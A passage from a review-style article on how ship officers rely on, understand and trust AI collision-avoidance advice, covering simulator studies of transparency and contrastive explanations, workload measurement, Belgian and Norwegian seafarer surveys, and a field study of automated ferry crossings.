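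Professional experience offers some protection against over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites earlier research in which less experienced physicians more often changed their diagnosis when a system disagreed with them. It also uses a stricter test of over-reliance than the Caskade experiments, counting only cases in which wrong advice reversed a correct initial judgement. If Caskade wrongly told a student to turn left when the student already intended to, the student followed bad advice but was not misled by it. The 57% in the second experiment therefore overstates how often Caskade's advice led students to abandon a better turn.

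Experts can also miss errors in a system's advice. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), professional pilots chose an airport for a diverted flight with the help of an AI system. In one scenario, heavy traffic made Hanover a bad choice, but the system did not account for it. Among the pilots who received recommendations, only two thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who ignored the system's recommendations. The others had the training to spot the problem but did not raise it. An officer whose system has no data on a fishing boat is in a similar situation.

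No published experiment appears to have recommended deliberately wrong manoeuvres to certificated deck officers and counted how many they followed. The closest is the route-sharing study by Aylward and colleagues, but it tested the effect of extra information, and the displayed routes were genuine. *Digital technologies can modify the decision making process on ship bridges* put experienced masters and inexperienced people through the same foggy coastal scenario, and reports that the inexperienced could also find a safe way out within the rules. It tested decision support rather than resistance to bad advice. Other researchers have had seafarers diagnose a failing autopilot, which is a different task from judging a plausible suggestion.

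An experiment could record each officer's plan before showing any advice, then make a few of the suggestions wrong. To test whether trust is calibrated, the errors could depend on conditions. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* used an aid for identifying ships that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog.

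The main obstacle is the number of officers needed. Wrong suggestions have to be rare, or officers will be on their guard, so each might see only one in a session. To estimate the share who follow it with a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, an experiment would need almost 100 officers. With 19, the size of the Swedish trial, the margin would be more than 20 points.

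## Whether explaining the advice helps, and what it costs in workload

Officers might spot a wrong suggestion more easily if they knew how the system had reached it. In the second Caskade experiment, students saw only a percentage confidence rating, which had no clear effect. Researchers in Norway have tested fuller displays, which can show what the system perceives and plans (transparency) or why it chose that plan (explanation).

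Both take time to read. In most of these studies, the navigators were supervising an autonomous ship rather than standing a watch. An officer on a crewed bridge has usually been following the traffic for a while and may need less help to understand it.

### What seven students understood from a route alone

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, gave seven navigators almost no explanation, to see how much they could work out for themselves. All were final-year deck officer students with at least two years at sea. Each imagined supervising eight ships from a control centre ashore. When a ship needed a decision, the student went to its simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre. An ECDIS showed a suggested route, which the autopilot would follow unless the student intervened.

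The system was a mock-up, and an experienced navigator had chosen its suggested routes beforehand. Four of the eight scenarios had a clearly better solution than the suggested route, though following it would not have caused a collision. The encounters came from real traffic around a ferry crossing in a Norwegian fjord.

In simple encounters, the students could usually infer the reason for a route from the traffic and the COLREGs. Five of them said this was much harder when the system had to consider more than one ship. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the route appeared to turn to port and cross ahead of both. It actually passed behind the first ship before turning to port to leave more room for the second. Such a route is easy to misread because a line on a chart shows where own ship will go but not where the other ships will be when it gets there. This was one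 of the poorer routes, so a student who rejected it for crossing ahead of both ships would have made the right decision for a mistaken reason.

After the eight scenarios, the students marked their answers on scales that the researchers converted to percentages.

| Question | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it to understand the system's reasoning? | 87% | 65–100% |
| How accurate were the suggestions? | 60% | 20–88% |
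| How easy was it to understand how the system reached them? | 59% | 21–78% |
| How comfortable would you be relying on it for critical decisions? | 44% | 16–75% |
| How well did you understand how it builds its picture of the traffic? | 40% | 11–69% |

Students who found the suggestions easy to understand also tended to rate them as accurate, with a correlation of about 0.89 calculated from the seven students' scores. Since half of the routes were poor, suggestions that were easy to understand may have seemed better than they were. But students who liked the system may have given it high marks for everything, and seven people are too few to tell.

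All seven wanted to run the suggested manoeuvre forward in time, which AIM's "play ahead" feature already allows. All seven also thought the system should show how it forms its picture of the traffic. Four wanted to know which COLREGs rule it had applied and the reasons for the manoeuvre. Three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of preference.

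Madsen and colleagues do not report how often the students followed the poorer routes. No student saw a version with explanations, so the trial shows what navigators feel they lack but not whether having it would improve their decisions.

### Layers of information

Later studies measured situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is around the ship, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the crossing encounter described earlier, an officer at the first level has seen the other ship, at the second knows that own ship must give way, and at the third can picture where both ships will be in ten minutes.

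*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments, which had 34 navigators. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by the same researchers, describes the groundwork. They expected that showing all the information at once would overload the navigator, so they divided it into layers. A collision avoidance system detects other ships, analyses the risk and then chooses a manoeuvre, but the layers present these steps in reverse because a navigator first needs to know what the ship is about to do.

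| Layer | What it adds to the radar picture |
|---|---|
| Decisions and planned actions | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, the next course and speed, and whether own ship intends to give way |
| Reasoning | The ship on a collision course in red, another relevant ship in orange, the type of encounter, and where own ship has room to manoeuvre |
| Inputs | Every detected target with its classification, and the state of the sensors |

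In the earlier example of the undetected fishing boat, the first layer would show own ship's track running towards the boat. An officer who had seen the boat would want to know whether the system had classed the distance as safe or had not detected the boat. The third layer would show that it had not been detected, because there would be no symbol at its position. None of the layers would reveal the boat to an officer who had not already seen it.

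The experiment used four levels of transparency, which varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. They interpreted this information in 16 traffic situations. In the simple situations, own ship was free to turn in any direction, while in the complex ones an obstacle such as a buoy or another ship ruled out some manoeuvres. Own ship was never on a collision course with two ships at once, so the complex situations did not include the kind of encounter that had confused Madsen's students.

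Greater transparency improved situation awareness and did not increase mental workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and slowed the navigators down at every level of transparency. The exception was that when they could see more of the system's reasoning, they understood it about as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic.

Navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. The summary of van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, lists "effects on SA [situation awareness] and task performance, but not on mental workload", which is easy to misread as an improvement in every performance measure.

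Whether the extra time matters depends on how long the officer has to decide. If the reasoning took 20 seconds to read, the officer in the earlier crossing encounter could easily spare the time, but one of Madsen's students with only a minute to decide would lose a third of it.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested similar layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, which fits the earlier students' wish to see how the manoeuvre would play out. But the layers did not improve all three levels of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed that participants tended to make decisions passively. A clear preview of the system's plan may encourage navigators to check whether the plan will work without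 looking for a better one.

Van de Merwe's navigators had to interpret the system's plans, not accept or reject them, so the experiment does not show whether transparency helps people to refuse bad advice. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews some evidence from other fields, covering 17 experiments, most of them on military tasks. Three found that people judged a system's proposals more accurately when they could see more of how it worked. But in another, licensed nuclear plant operators carried out fewer checks and detected fewer process faults when separate displays showed them what the automation was doing. Twelve of the 17 used students or other people without professional experience of the task.

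According to Zhang and colleagues, explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. This does not necessarily count against explanations, because a good explanation of bad advice should reduce trust. *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey designed to ask seafarers about both understanding and trust.

### How a contrastive explanation works

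A navigator who doubts a suggestion often has another manoeuvre in mind and wants to know why the system did not choose it. A contrastive explanation shows why by comparing the two manoeuvres. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a program that generates such explanations for an existing collision avoidance planner.

The planner tries many combinations of course and speed and gives each one seven penalties: for collision risk, breaking the COLREGs, what Jose and colleagues call transitions, departing from the autopilot's intended course, departing from its intended speed, changing the previous course, and changing the previous speed. Like Caskade, it adds up the penalties and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

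To explain the choice, the program takes each cost, f, and subtracts the alternative's figure from the chosen manoeuvre's:

difference = f(chosen) − f(alternative)

A negative difference means the chosen manoeuvre is better on that cost. The program finds the most negative difference and names only that cost, to avoid overloading the navigator. It expresses the cost in terms a navigator would recognize, such as the CPA for the risk of collision or a rule number for a breach of the COLREGs.

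The table applies this to the earlier crossing encounter. It uses the CPAs calculated there, but the costs are invented. The three costs not shown are zero for every manoeuvre.

| | 30° to starboard (chosen) | Hold course and speed | 30° to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA | 1.4 miles | 0.2 miles | 1.8 miles |
| Risk of collision | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Departing from the intended course | 3 | 0 | 3 |
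| Changing the previous course | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost | 8 | 30 | 17 |

The starboard turn is better than holding course by 17 on the risk of collision and by 10 on the COLREGs. The explanation therefore cites the risk of collision and states that the turn gives a CPA of 1.4 miles instead of 0.2. The starboard turn is better than the port turn only on the COLREGs, so that explanation cites Rule 15 and omits that the port turn would leave more room.

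That omission does no harm here, because the starboard turn is the right choice. But if the designers had given the rules too little weight, so that the port turn's cost for breaking the COLREGs was 0.5 instead of 10, that turn's total would fall to 7.5 and the planner would choose it. The explanation would then cite its larger CPA, 1.8 miles against 1.4, which is true but leaves out the reason an officer should refuse, that the turn breaks the COLREGs. Explanations of this kind could therefore make bad advice more persuasive. Adding the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre compares worst would help, but it would give officers another line to read.

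A contrastive explanation also cannot show that the planner is missing data. If the planner had no data on the fishing boat, it would still recommend the 30° turn to starboard and give the same reason. The layer that shows the system's inputs is more useful for this kind of error, while a contrastive explanation is more useful when the system has the right data but weighs it badly.

The planner also re-evaluates its choice every five seconds, and each explanation covers only the next change of course or speed. Such an explanation might not have helped Madsen's students understand the route they misread, where the port turn made sense only as the second step.

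### Four officers and sixteen proposals

Jose and colleagues showed the explanations to four experienced mariners with current or past senior deck officer certificates. Each watched four videos of encounters and accepted or declined the system's proposed manoeuvre. The screen compared the proposal with the original route and with one alternative, such as a port turn or a reduction in speed. The researchers chose the kind of alternative for each encounter, and the program found the optimal manoeuvre of that kind.

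| Encounter | Officers who accepted |
|---|---|
| One ship head-on | 4 of 4 |
| One crossing ship | 4 of 4 |
| Two ships head-on | 1 of 4 |
| Two crossing ships, with own ship giving way to one and standing on for the other | 3 of 4 |

The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Every proposal came with an explanation, so the acceptances do not show that the explanations persuaded them. Eight of the acceptances came in encounters with a single ship, where the right manoeuvre was probably obvious. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the track on the screen was enough.

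In the encounter with two ships head-on, three of the four officers declined the planner's proposal. They wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the COLREGs. They may have understood the proposal, but a better explanation would not have changed their preference for a plan that depended on the other ships' agreement, which the planner could not seek. It is unclear whether their plan was safer, because the other ships in the videos kept to straight lines and could not reply. One officer said that comparing the alternatives had helped with the decision to accept in this encounter, and this must have been the fourth officer, since the others declined.

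The officers generally found that the explanations helped them understand the system, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or decline a proposal, possibly because the screen had no full ECDIS or ARPA display and no camera picture. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may be due to novelty.

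The conditions were also favourable, with a calm sea and no land to avoid, and the planner had the exact positions of the other vessels. Own ship was an eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots, which can recover from a poor decision far faster than a cargo ship. One officer thought comparisons would be more valuable on large ships, because their slow response makes the first choice matter more.

The evidence about workload comes from officers' ratings of how the explanations affected their ability to react quickly. Jose and colleagues interpret the ratings as a sign of more workload, probably from the extra information. But they did not measure workload or reaction time, and the officers could pause and rewind the videos. The comments were also mixed, and one officer suggested that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

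### Automation, side tasks and situation awareness

An officer reading an explanation is likely to have other work to do. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues tested how other tasks and an autopilot affect what people know about the situation, but their experiment included no advice or explanations.

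Sixteen students in Berlin, none of them mariners, navigated a simulated 75-metre cargo ship through a Danish fjord. Each steered one route by hand and let an autopilot follow another. Half of the students were interrupted only occasionally, by a beep to ignore or a fuel alarm to cancel. The other half were interrupted more often, and some of the interruptions required them to turn their view or memorize a four-digit number and recall it a minute later.

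Three times on each route, the researchers froze the simulator, hid the picture and asked, for example, how many vessels were close, how much water was under the keel and how the course would change at the next waypoint. This method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Madsen and colleagues also used in their 2025 study.

The extra tasks and the autopilot each lowered the students' situation awareness, which was lowest when they had both. Results for European and Chinese students did not differ significantly. Müller-Plath and colleagues conclude that the autopilot did not make up for the extra workload. They may be right, but with only eight students in each workload group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

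Projection suffered most, though part of this loss may have been harmless. Both projection questions were about the next waypoint, and students had less reason to remember it when the autopilot would make the turn. More worryingly, students on autopilot were also worse at reporting how many vessels were close. They were better at reporting buildings on the shore, so they had not simply stopped looking. The vessel result is fairly weak, however, because it is one of many comparisons and would have narrowly missed the usual significance threshold if the researchers had not assumed in advance that the autopilot could only do harm.

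When an officer accepts one of AIM's suggestions, the autopilot follows it, so officers who use AIM could lose track of the traffic in the same way. A preview of where every ship will be might restore some of the officer's ability to anticipate traffic, which automation weakens. That is another reason to take navigators' requests for a preview seriously. But an explanation that the officer has to read could also be one more interruption.

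### Why measured and reported workload can disagree

Van de Merwe's navigators had no higher workload when the system was more transparent, but ratings from Jose's officers point to an increase. Van de Merwe's experiment deserves more weight because it compared different levels of transparency and had 34 participants, while Jose's study had four. The findings conflict less than they seem to, though, because Jose and colleagues asked about reacting quickly, and van de Merwe's navigators did take longer to understand the system when it showed its reasoning. Both results suggest that explanations take extra time, but neither establishes that they make the work more mentally demanding.

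More information could increase or reduce workload. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* notes that it can save people from guessing at a cause, but that long descriptions and complex visuals take effort to process. An officer would probably be saved work by a coloured symbol that identifies the ship the system is avoiding, but probably not by a paragraph about seven costs.

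The result can also depend on how workload is measured. Researchers use people's own ratings, eye tracking, brain activity or task performance. In van de Merwe's review of other fields, only two experiments found that transparency raised workload. One recorded longer eye fixations, which could mean more effort or just more to look at. The other used NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire with separate ratings for different kinds of demand. The increase came mainly from the physical demand rating, and the experimenters attributed it to extra reading.

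*Dual Frequency Head Maps* explains that performance can hide workload because people work harder to keep their performance up. Suppose an officer tracks six ships correctly both with and without an explanation on the screen. With the explanation, the officer may still have less attention left for a seventh ship. A researcher could detect this by adding a small second task, such as reporting a light on the horizon, and measuring how long the officer takes to respond.

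Ratings have different weaknesses. People usually give them afterwards, when they may have forgotten a few very busy seconds. According to *Measuring aviator workload using EEG*, experts may also play down how hard they found a task because admitting difficulty could reflect badly on their competence. A certificated officer in a simulator has some reason to do the same, particularly with colleagues or an employer watching, so a low rating does not prove that the display was easy to use. An officer who dislikes a display may also rate it as demanding even if it did not overload them.

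Measures of situation awareness also disagree. In one experiment in van de Merwe's review, transparency improved awareness as measured by SAGAT, but not as people rated it themselves in a questionnaire, perhaps because the questionnaire measures confidence more than knowledge. An explanation could also make officers more confident without telling them anything useful about the traffic.

*Human Mental Workload*, a survey of research on the subject, finds that there is not yet a single reliable way to measure workload and that each kind of measure captures only part of it. For bridge displays, it would probably be most useful to show officers the same encounters with and without explanations, and to record how long they take to decide, how they respond to a second task and how they rate their own workload.

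### Explanations on demand or always on display

Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the navigator asks for them. The officer who could understand the first proposal from its track alone would then have had nothing extra to read. If explanations always appeared, officers might also stop reading them, as happens with repeated alerts, and miss the one that cites a rule they had overlooked.

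Explanations on request can also address the alternative the officer has in mind. An officer considering a larger turn to starboard learns little from an explanation that compares the advice with slowing down. Three of Jose's four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One thought comparisons with slowing down were unnecessary because ships rarely reduce speed to avoid a collision.

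The weakness of this approach is that the officer has to doubt the advice first. Someone who accepts suggestions without checking them will not ask for reasons. In heavy traffic, when an officer may most need an explanation, there is little time to request one. A navigator who misreads a route and feels sure that it crosses ahead of two ships also has no reason to ask what it does.

A sensible compromise would be to always show what the officer can take in at a glance, such as the planned track, the ships the system has considered and the rule it has applied, and to show the forward preview and written comparison only on request. Van de Merwe's layers already put the system's decisions first, and responses were slower when the display showed the system's reasoning, which is a reason to keep that part brief. None of these studies compared such a display with constant or purely on-demand explanations,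 so this suggestion is an inference.

Zhang and colleagues propose software that would estimate the operator's state from signs such as slow responses, combine this with the traffic and visibility, and adjust the amount and timing of the explanation. This could help an officer who would never think to ask for one. But a slow response could mean that the officer is overloaded or is carefully watching another ship through binoculars. If the software also cut explanations back whenever traffic was heavy, officers would get less explanation in encounters with several ships, where Madsen's students had the most trouble understanding the advice.

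## What officers say in the Belgian and Norwegian surveys

Researchers can reach far more officers with a survey than with a simulator. In Belgium, researchers showed seafarers the output of an AI assistant and asked what they thought of it. A much larger Norwegian survey covered automation in general and ships that sail themselves. Norwegian researchers also spent nine days aboard ferries that can cross by themselves.

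### Sixty-six answers about a simulated assistant

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network from December 2025 to mid-April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the questionnaire, 66 completed it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and half of the 62 who gave their experience had spent more than six years at sea. Most of those who dropped out did so within ten minutes. Those who stayed may have been more patient with technology than those who left, which would make the results somewhat too favourable.

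Each respondent imagined being the master of a ship whose officer of the watch had called them late about an unclear close encounter. They looked at still images of an ECDIS and an AIS display and wrote down what they noticed, what concerned them and what they would do. They then saw the same images with the assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had counted towards it.

The first scenario was an ordinary encounter in which the correct action under the rules was clear. The second was ambiguous, with four additional vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. Neither used a working AI. The researchers drew the assistant's output to match the correct decision supplied by a captain on the team, so the assistant was never wrong. They called it a "maritime assistant" rather than an AI to avoid confusion and negative reactions. That was reasonable, but officers might respond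 less warmly to a product sold as AI.

After each scenario, respondents rated statements about the assistant from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median answer was 2 for negative statements, such as those calling the assistant deceptive or suspicious, and 3 for positive ones. Respondents therefore neither distrusted the assistant nor positively trusted it. They had little difficulty understanding its output, even though it left out much of what navigators in the Norwegian transparency studies had wanted, such as a forward preview.

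Trust did not change significantly between the two scenarios. The article gives a p-value of 0.936, the same figure it gives for the questionnaire's reliability in the second scenario, so one of the two may be a copying error. The answers look similar in any case. This stability is weak evidence about whether trust was calibrated, because the assistant was equally reliable both times and respondents never saw how an encounter turned out. The second scenario had more traffic but gave them no new evidence about the assistant.

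Jirak and colleagues also tested whether age or time at sea made a difference, using five groups for each. Before the scenarios, respondents completed a questionnaire on technology anxiety, and most disagreed with statements such as "I am not a technology person". The table gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of differences at least as large as those observed if the groups were alike.

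| | By age | By time at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Technology anxiety | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Trust after the clear scenario | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Trust after the ambiguous scenario | 0.06 | 0.22 |

None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 0.06 might reflect a real age difference in complicated traffic, but if the six tests were independent, at least one would be that low by chance about a third of the time. The groups were also small. Only five respondents had spent between four and 12 months at sea, and only seven had spent less. The survey therefore does not support the idea that older seafarers distrust such systems, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

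### Why few respondents changed their plans

The statement "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do" had a median of 2, meaning that respondents somewhat disagreed. This may well mean that they agreed with the advice rather than rejected it. Most respondents had already assessed the traffic and chosen an action much as the researchers expected. The assistant then proposed the correct action, so most of them had nothing to change.

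If 53 of the 66 had already planned the right manoeuvre and the other 13 switched to it after seeing the advice, the assistant would have corrected every mistake and all 66 would have agreed with it. The median answer would still come from one of the 53 who changed nothing.

A respondent determined to ignore the assistant would also have disagreed with the statement, so the median cannot separate the two, and Jirak and colleagues do not publish a comparison of each person's decisions before and after the advice. Answers to this part of the questionnaire did not differ significantly between the scenarios. Jirak and colleagues do note a slight shift towards agreement in the ambiguous scenario, which might mean that seafarers are readier to consult an assistant when they are unsure.

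The questionnaire also included the statement "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant". This is more relevant, but an override can be justified, so agreeing does not necessarily show distrust. Respondents were also predicting, at a computer, how they would handle a disagreement that most of them had no occasion to have during the survey. The Caskade students, who did face wrong advice, followed more than half of it.

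### Fears of over-reliance and bad data

The written answers are more informative than the ratings. Respondents worried about sensor failures and GPS interference, including spoofing, in which someone transmits false position signals. An assistant with a false position could apply the COLREGs correctly to an encounter that differs from the real one. Some respondents doubted that an assistant could handle a series of connected encounters rather than one at a time. Others expected more distraction and more alarms on the bridge.

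Respondents worried most about over-reliance, especially among junior officers. One wrote that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself". Another feared that juniors would no longer learn to judge traffic.

Yet respondents also said that one advantage of the assistant was the confidence it could give young officers. Both could be right, depending on when the officer looks at the advice. A junior officer who has already made a plan and sees that the advice matches it may act sooner and call the master with a clearer account. One who waits for the advice before making a plan gets no practice at planning.

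One respondent pointed out that officers could use the time saved to consider information the assistant might not have. This would be a good division of labour if officers did spend the time that way.

Respondents saw no failures in the survey, so these fears probably come from experience with other bridge equipment or from what they have heard about AI. The fears are still useful as a list of what to test.

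### Pride and distrust in the 2023 Norwegian survey

The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Spørreundersøkelsen maritim sikkerhet* ("The survey on maritime safety") reports about 8,400 respondents from cargo ships, passenger ships and fishing vessels. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a doctoral researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), analysed the answers of the 2,016 bridge officers among them, of whom 1,789 were Norwegian. Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* describes the survey as covering more than 8,000 bridge officers, but that is the approximate number of seafarers of all kinds who took part.

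The survey had 160 questions, most of them about other aspects of safety, and took nearly half an hour. It went to 34,000 e-mail addresses, and there were also 1,000 telephone interviews, according to a presentation of the results, *Spørreundersøkelsen maritim sikkerhet* (Flatebø and Sørskår, 2023). If the 8,400 answers include those interviews, about 22% of the people e-mailed replied.

Aalberg reports in *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* that bridge officers' trust in the automated systems already on their ships averaged 4.08 out of 5. Trust in increased autonomy averaged only 2.19, but that figure covers nearly 7,000 seafarers, not just bridge officers, so the gap does not exactly measure how officers' own opinions differ. Still, his doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), reports the same pattern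 among officers, who generally trust existing automation but doubt that autonomous ships will be safe.

The two scores also come from different questions. For existing systems, officers rated statements such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems". For autonomy, seafarers rated whether self-driving vessels would make seafaring safer and whether increased automation on board would contribute to safety. Someone could expect an autonomous ship to steer reliably and still think it less safe, because there would be nobody aboard to fight a fire. So part of the gap may not reflect trust in the technology.

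Officers who were more committed to their profession trusted autonomy less. After allowing for age, experience, ship type, nationality and several other factors, Aalberg found that the autonomy score was 21% lower for each additional point on the five-point commitment scale. Commitment was very high, averaging 4.67, and about half of respondents gave the highest answer on pride.

However, pride does not explain all the distrust. If officers with the maximum commitment score gave autonomy 2.1, then at that rate officers one point lower would give it about 2.7, which is still below the midpoint of 3.

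The direction of causation is also uncertain. Pride may make officers resist a technology that would take over their work, as Aalberg suggests, but a debate about replacing crews might also lead sceptical officers to assert their pride more strongly. The correlation could also partly reflect some people's tendency to choose the ends of a scale. An officer who "completely agrees" about pride and "completely disagrees" about autonomy would add to the correlation even if the two attitudes were unconnected.

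Among the proudest officers, the younger ones had the least faith in autonomy. Aalberg guesses that this is because they have more of their careers to lose. The survey had no questions about job security, so it can't be used to test this. He thinks the scepticism has more to do with changes to the work itself. Captains in particular have long had great independence and authority.

Seafarers on domestic ferries were among those who trusted autonomy least. In the same survey, 71% of 1,115 ferry employees disagreed that their ships had enough crew to be safe. People who already think their crews are too small have good reason to be wary of a technology that its supporters promote partly as an answer to the shortage of seafarers.

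### What 1,009 officers wrote

About half of the bridge officers (1,009) also wrote comments on what matters for safety as ships become more automated. Aalberg and his colleague Trond Kongsvik analysed the comments with a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Researchers then read typical comments from each group and name its theme.

The researchers found 12 themes, which *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News) lists with examples. Several concern reliability, backup systems and the ability to take manual control. One officer wrote that existing systems have too many unreliable sensors to run without supervision. Others asked who would evacuate the passengers or do the maintenance, and some warned companies not to use automation as an excuse to cut safety crew.

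Another theme was how ships behave in rough conditions. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it took the bad-weather route that crews use. This worry is partly about predictability, since the officer expects other ships to follow a local custom that may not be in any rule book.

Aalberg was surprised that many officers were most concerned about their own skills. One complained that "crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything". This officer feared dependence on alarms, while the Antwerp respondents feared having too many. The two problems can make each other worse, because officers who have stopped looking for trouble need alarms more, and frequent alarms make it harder to notice which one matters.

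The comments show what concerns officers but not how common each concern is among officers in general. Half of the 2,016 respondents left no comment, and people with strong opinions are usually more willing to comment. The subject was also automation and autonomy in general, so some comments are about power failure on unmanned ships and others are about too many alarms on crewed ones.

### How ferry crews came to trust automatic crossing

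In the Norwegian work, only the field study observed automation in use. Aalberg, Wahl and Lamvik (2023), in *Adopt or adapt?*, describe nine days aboard six car ferries on three routes, where they interviewed 33 crew members, 19 of them bridge officers.

The ferries had auto-crossing, which, unlike an ordinary autopilot, keeps the ship on a planned route and controls its speed so that it reaches set points on time. Some of the ferries could also dock automatically. Auto-crossing does not warn of other ships or avoid them, so the navigator still has to keep a full look-out and take over when the ferry must give way.

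Aalberg, Holen and colleagues (2024) report in *Does it do the same as we would?* that crews were sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it, sometimes too much. Navigators watched the system cross, compared it with how a good navigator would sail, and trusted it more as it met that standard. Seeing it for themselves mattered more than assurances from others. The shortest of the three crossings took about 10 minutes, so a navigator on that route could watch the system repeat the trip many times in a working week.

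Navigators also used the system in ways its designers had not planned. Near the quay, an alarm tells the navigator to take manual control. If nobody responds, more alarms follow, and eventually the system stops the ferry and holds it in place. The company's procedure was to take over at any alarm. One captain preferred to wait for the third or fourth, because taking over at the first made it harder to dock smoothly. He had discussed this with the other navigators on the route and believed that they all did the same.

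Some crews went further and deliberately let the alarms run out, in fog or when another ferry occupied the quay. The system then held the ferry still, and the captain could concentrate on looking around. They had first tried this on a calm evening, and the story spread among the shifts.

These captains were overriding the alarms, not ignoring them, since they knew what the alarms meant and had decided to wait. Aalberg and colleagues think the late takeover probably reduces safety margins, because the ferry arrives faster. They are more sympathetic to the stop in fog, which frees the captain's attention at a difficult moment. But they point out that a captain cannot know every effect of using a complex system this way. Habit is another risk, because a captain who always waits for the third alarm may also wait when the first one sounds for some other reason.

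The crews valued the system as a tool. One navigator said it left two people free to concentrate on the look-out. The crews also saw it as a safeguard if the navigator fell ill, because the ferry would stop by itself. But some worried about losing the feel of manual handling, and one wondered what passengers thought he was doing on the bridge. On one ferry, the crew decided for themselves that new navigators must learn to sail with the autopilot, with auto-crossing and by hand.

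### Why an off switch matters

According to Norwegian SciTech News, Aalberg thinks officers trust autopilots mainly because they remain in control and can switch the autopilot off. An officer who can take over at any moment does not need to believe that the autopilot will handle every situation, only to see that it is handling the present one. If the ship drifts off course in a strong current, the officer can steer by hand for a while and lose very little.

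An autonomous ship without a crew would need much more trust. The officer would have to believe that it could cope with fog, a blackout, a fire and an erratic fishing boat with nobody aboard to step in. Few such ships exist, so most officers have never seen one work. Aalberg accepts that some opinions may rest on rumour. Even so, officers can reasonably ask for stronger evidence when there is no way to recover from a failure.

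The off switch protects the ship only if the officer notices the failure in time and can still navigate without the system. Auto-crossing gives no collision warning, so a navigator who relies on it too heavily may not realize it is time to take over. Officers who fear losing their skills partly worry that they could not take over safely after switching the system off.

### How far the answers apply to AI advice

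Like an autopilot, an AI adviser leaves the officer in charge and free to decline what it proposes. But it also offers an opinion on who should give way and when, a kind of judgement the ferry crews did not trust machines to make. So neither a high score for existing automation nor a low score for autonomy predicts whether officers will trust a suggested manoeuvre.

Some of the stated concerns apply to advice much better than others.

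| Concern | On a crewed ship with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Faulty sensors or false positions | Applies fully, since bad data can produce a wrong alert or suggestion |
| Loss of skill and attention | Applies, especially if officers see the advice before making a plan |
| Crews who wait for alarms | Applies to target alerts |
| Poor choices in heavy weather | Applies if the system leaves waves out of its suggestions |
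| Too few people for an emergency | Applies only if the company cuts the crew because of the system |
| Nobody aboard to take over | Does not apply |

The ferry crews' test of trust, whether the system sailed as they did, also works less well for advice. They had sailed their route for years and knew what a good crossing looked like, so a system that matched them was probably sailing well. But an adviser is most useful when it disagrees with the officer for a good reason, such as having detected a boat that nobody has seen. An officer who trusts it only when it agrees will discount such advice. The Swedish navigators showed some of this tendency when they turned against AIM after an early disagreement.

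Local custom is likely to cause another kind of disagreement. Some ferry captains told Aalberg that they give way to large cruise ships even when their own ferry is the stand-on vessel, because the cruise ships' crews expect it and a ferry turns more easily. An adviser that followed the COLREGs strictly would recommend holding course and speed. The captain would have a reason to override it, but a cruise ship with the same adviser might give way as the rules require, so that both vessels turned at once.

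Norwegian researchers and companies have since worked on systems closer to AI advice. In a project called SAFEMATE, the ship classification society DNV, a ferry company, NTNU and two equipment makers developed and tested decision support that detects uncharted obstacles and notifies the navigator, according to DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety*. Researchers could ask navigators who have used such a system for some months whether they trust its alerts, then compare the answers with what the navigators did when the alerts came.

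## Differences by experience, rank and nationality

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* reports no significant differences in trust by age or time at sea. Yet people commonly claim that junior officers follow AI advice too readily and that senior officers distrust it, and the Antwerp respondents shared the concern about juniors. A simulator study at Newcastle University and an experiment led from Delft University of Technology provide more evidence, but neither gave officers advice they could accept or reject.

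### Four differences that are easy to confuse

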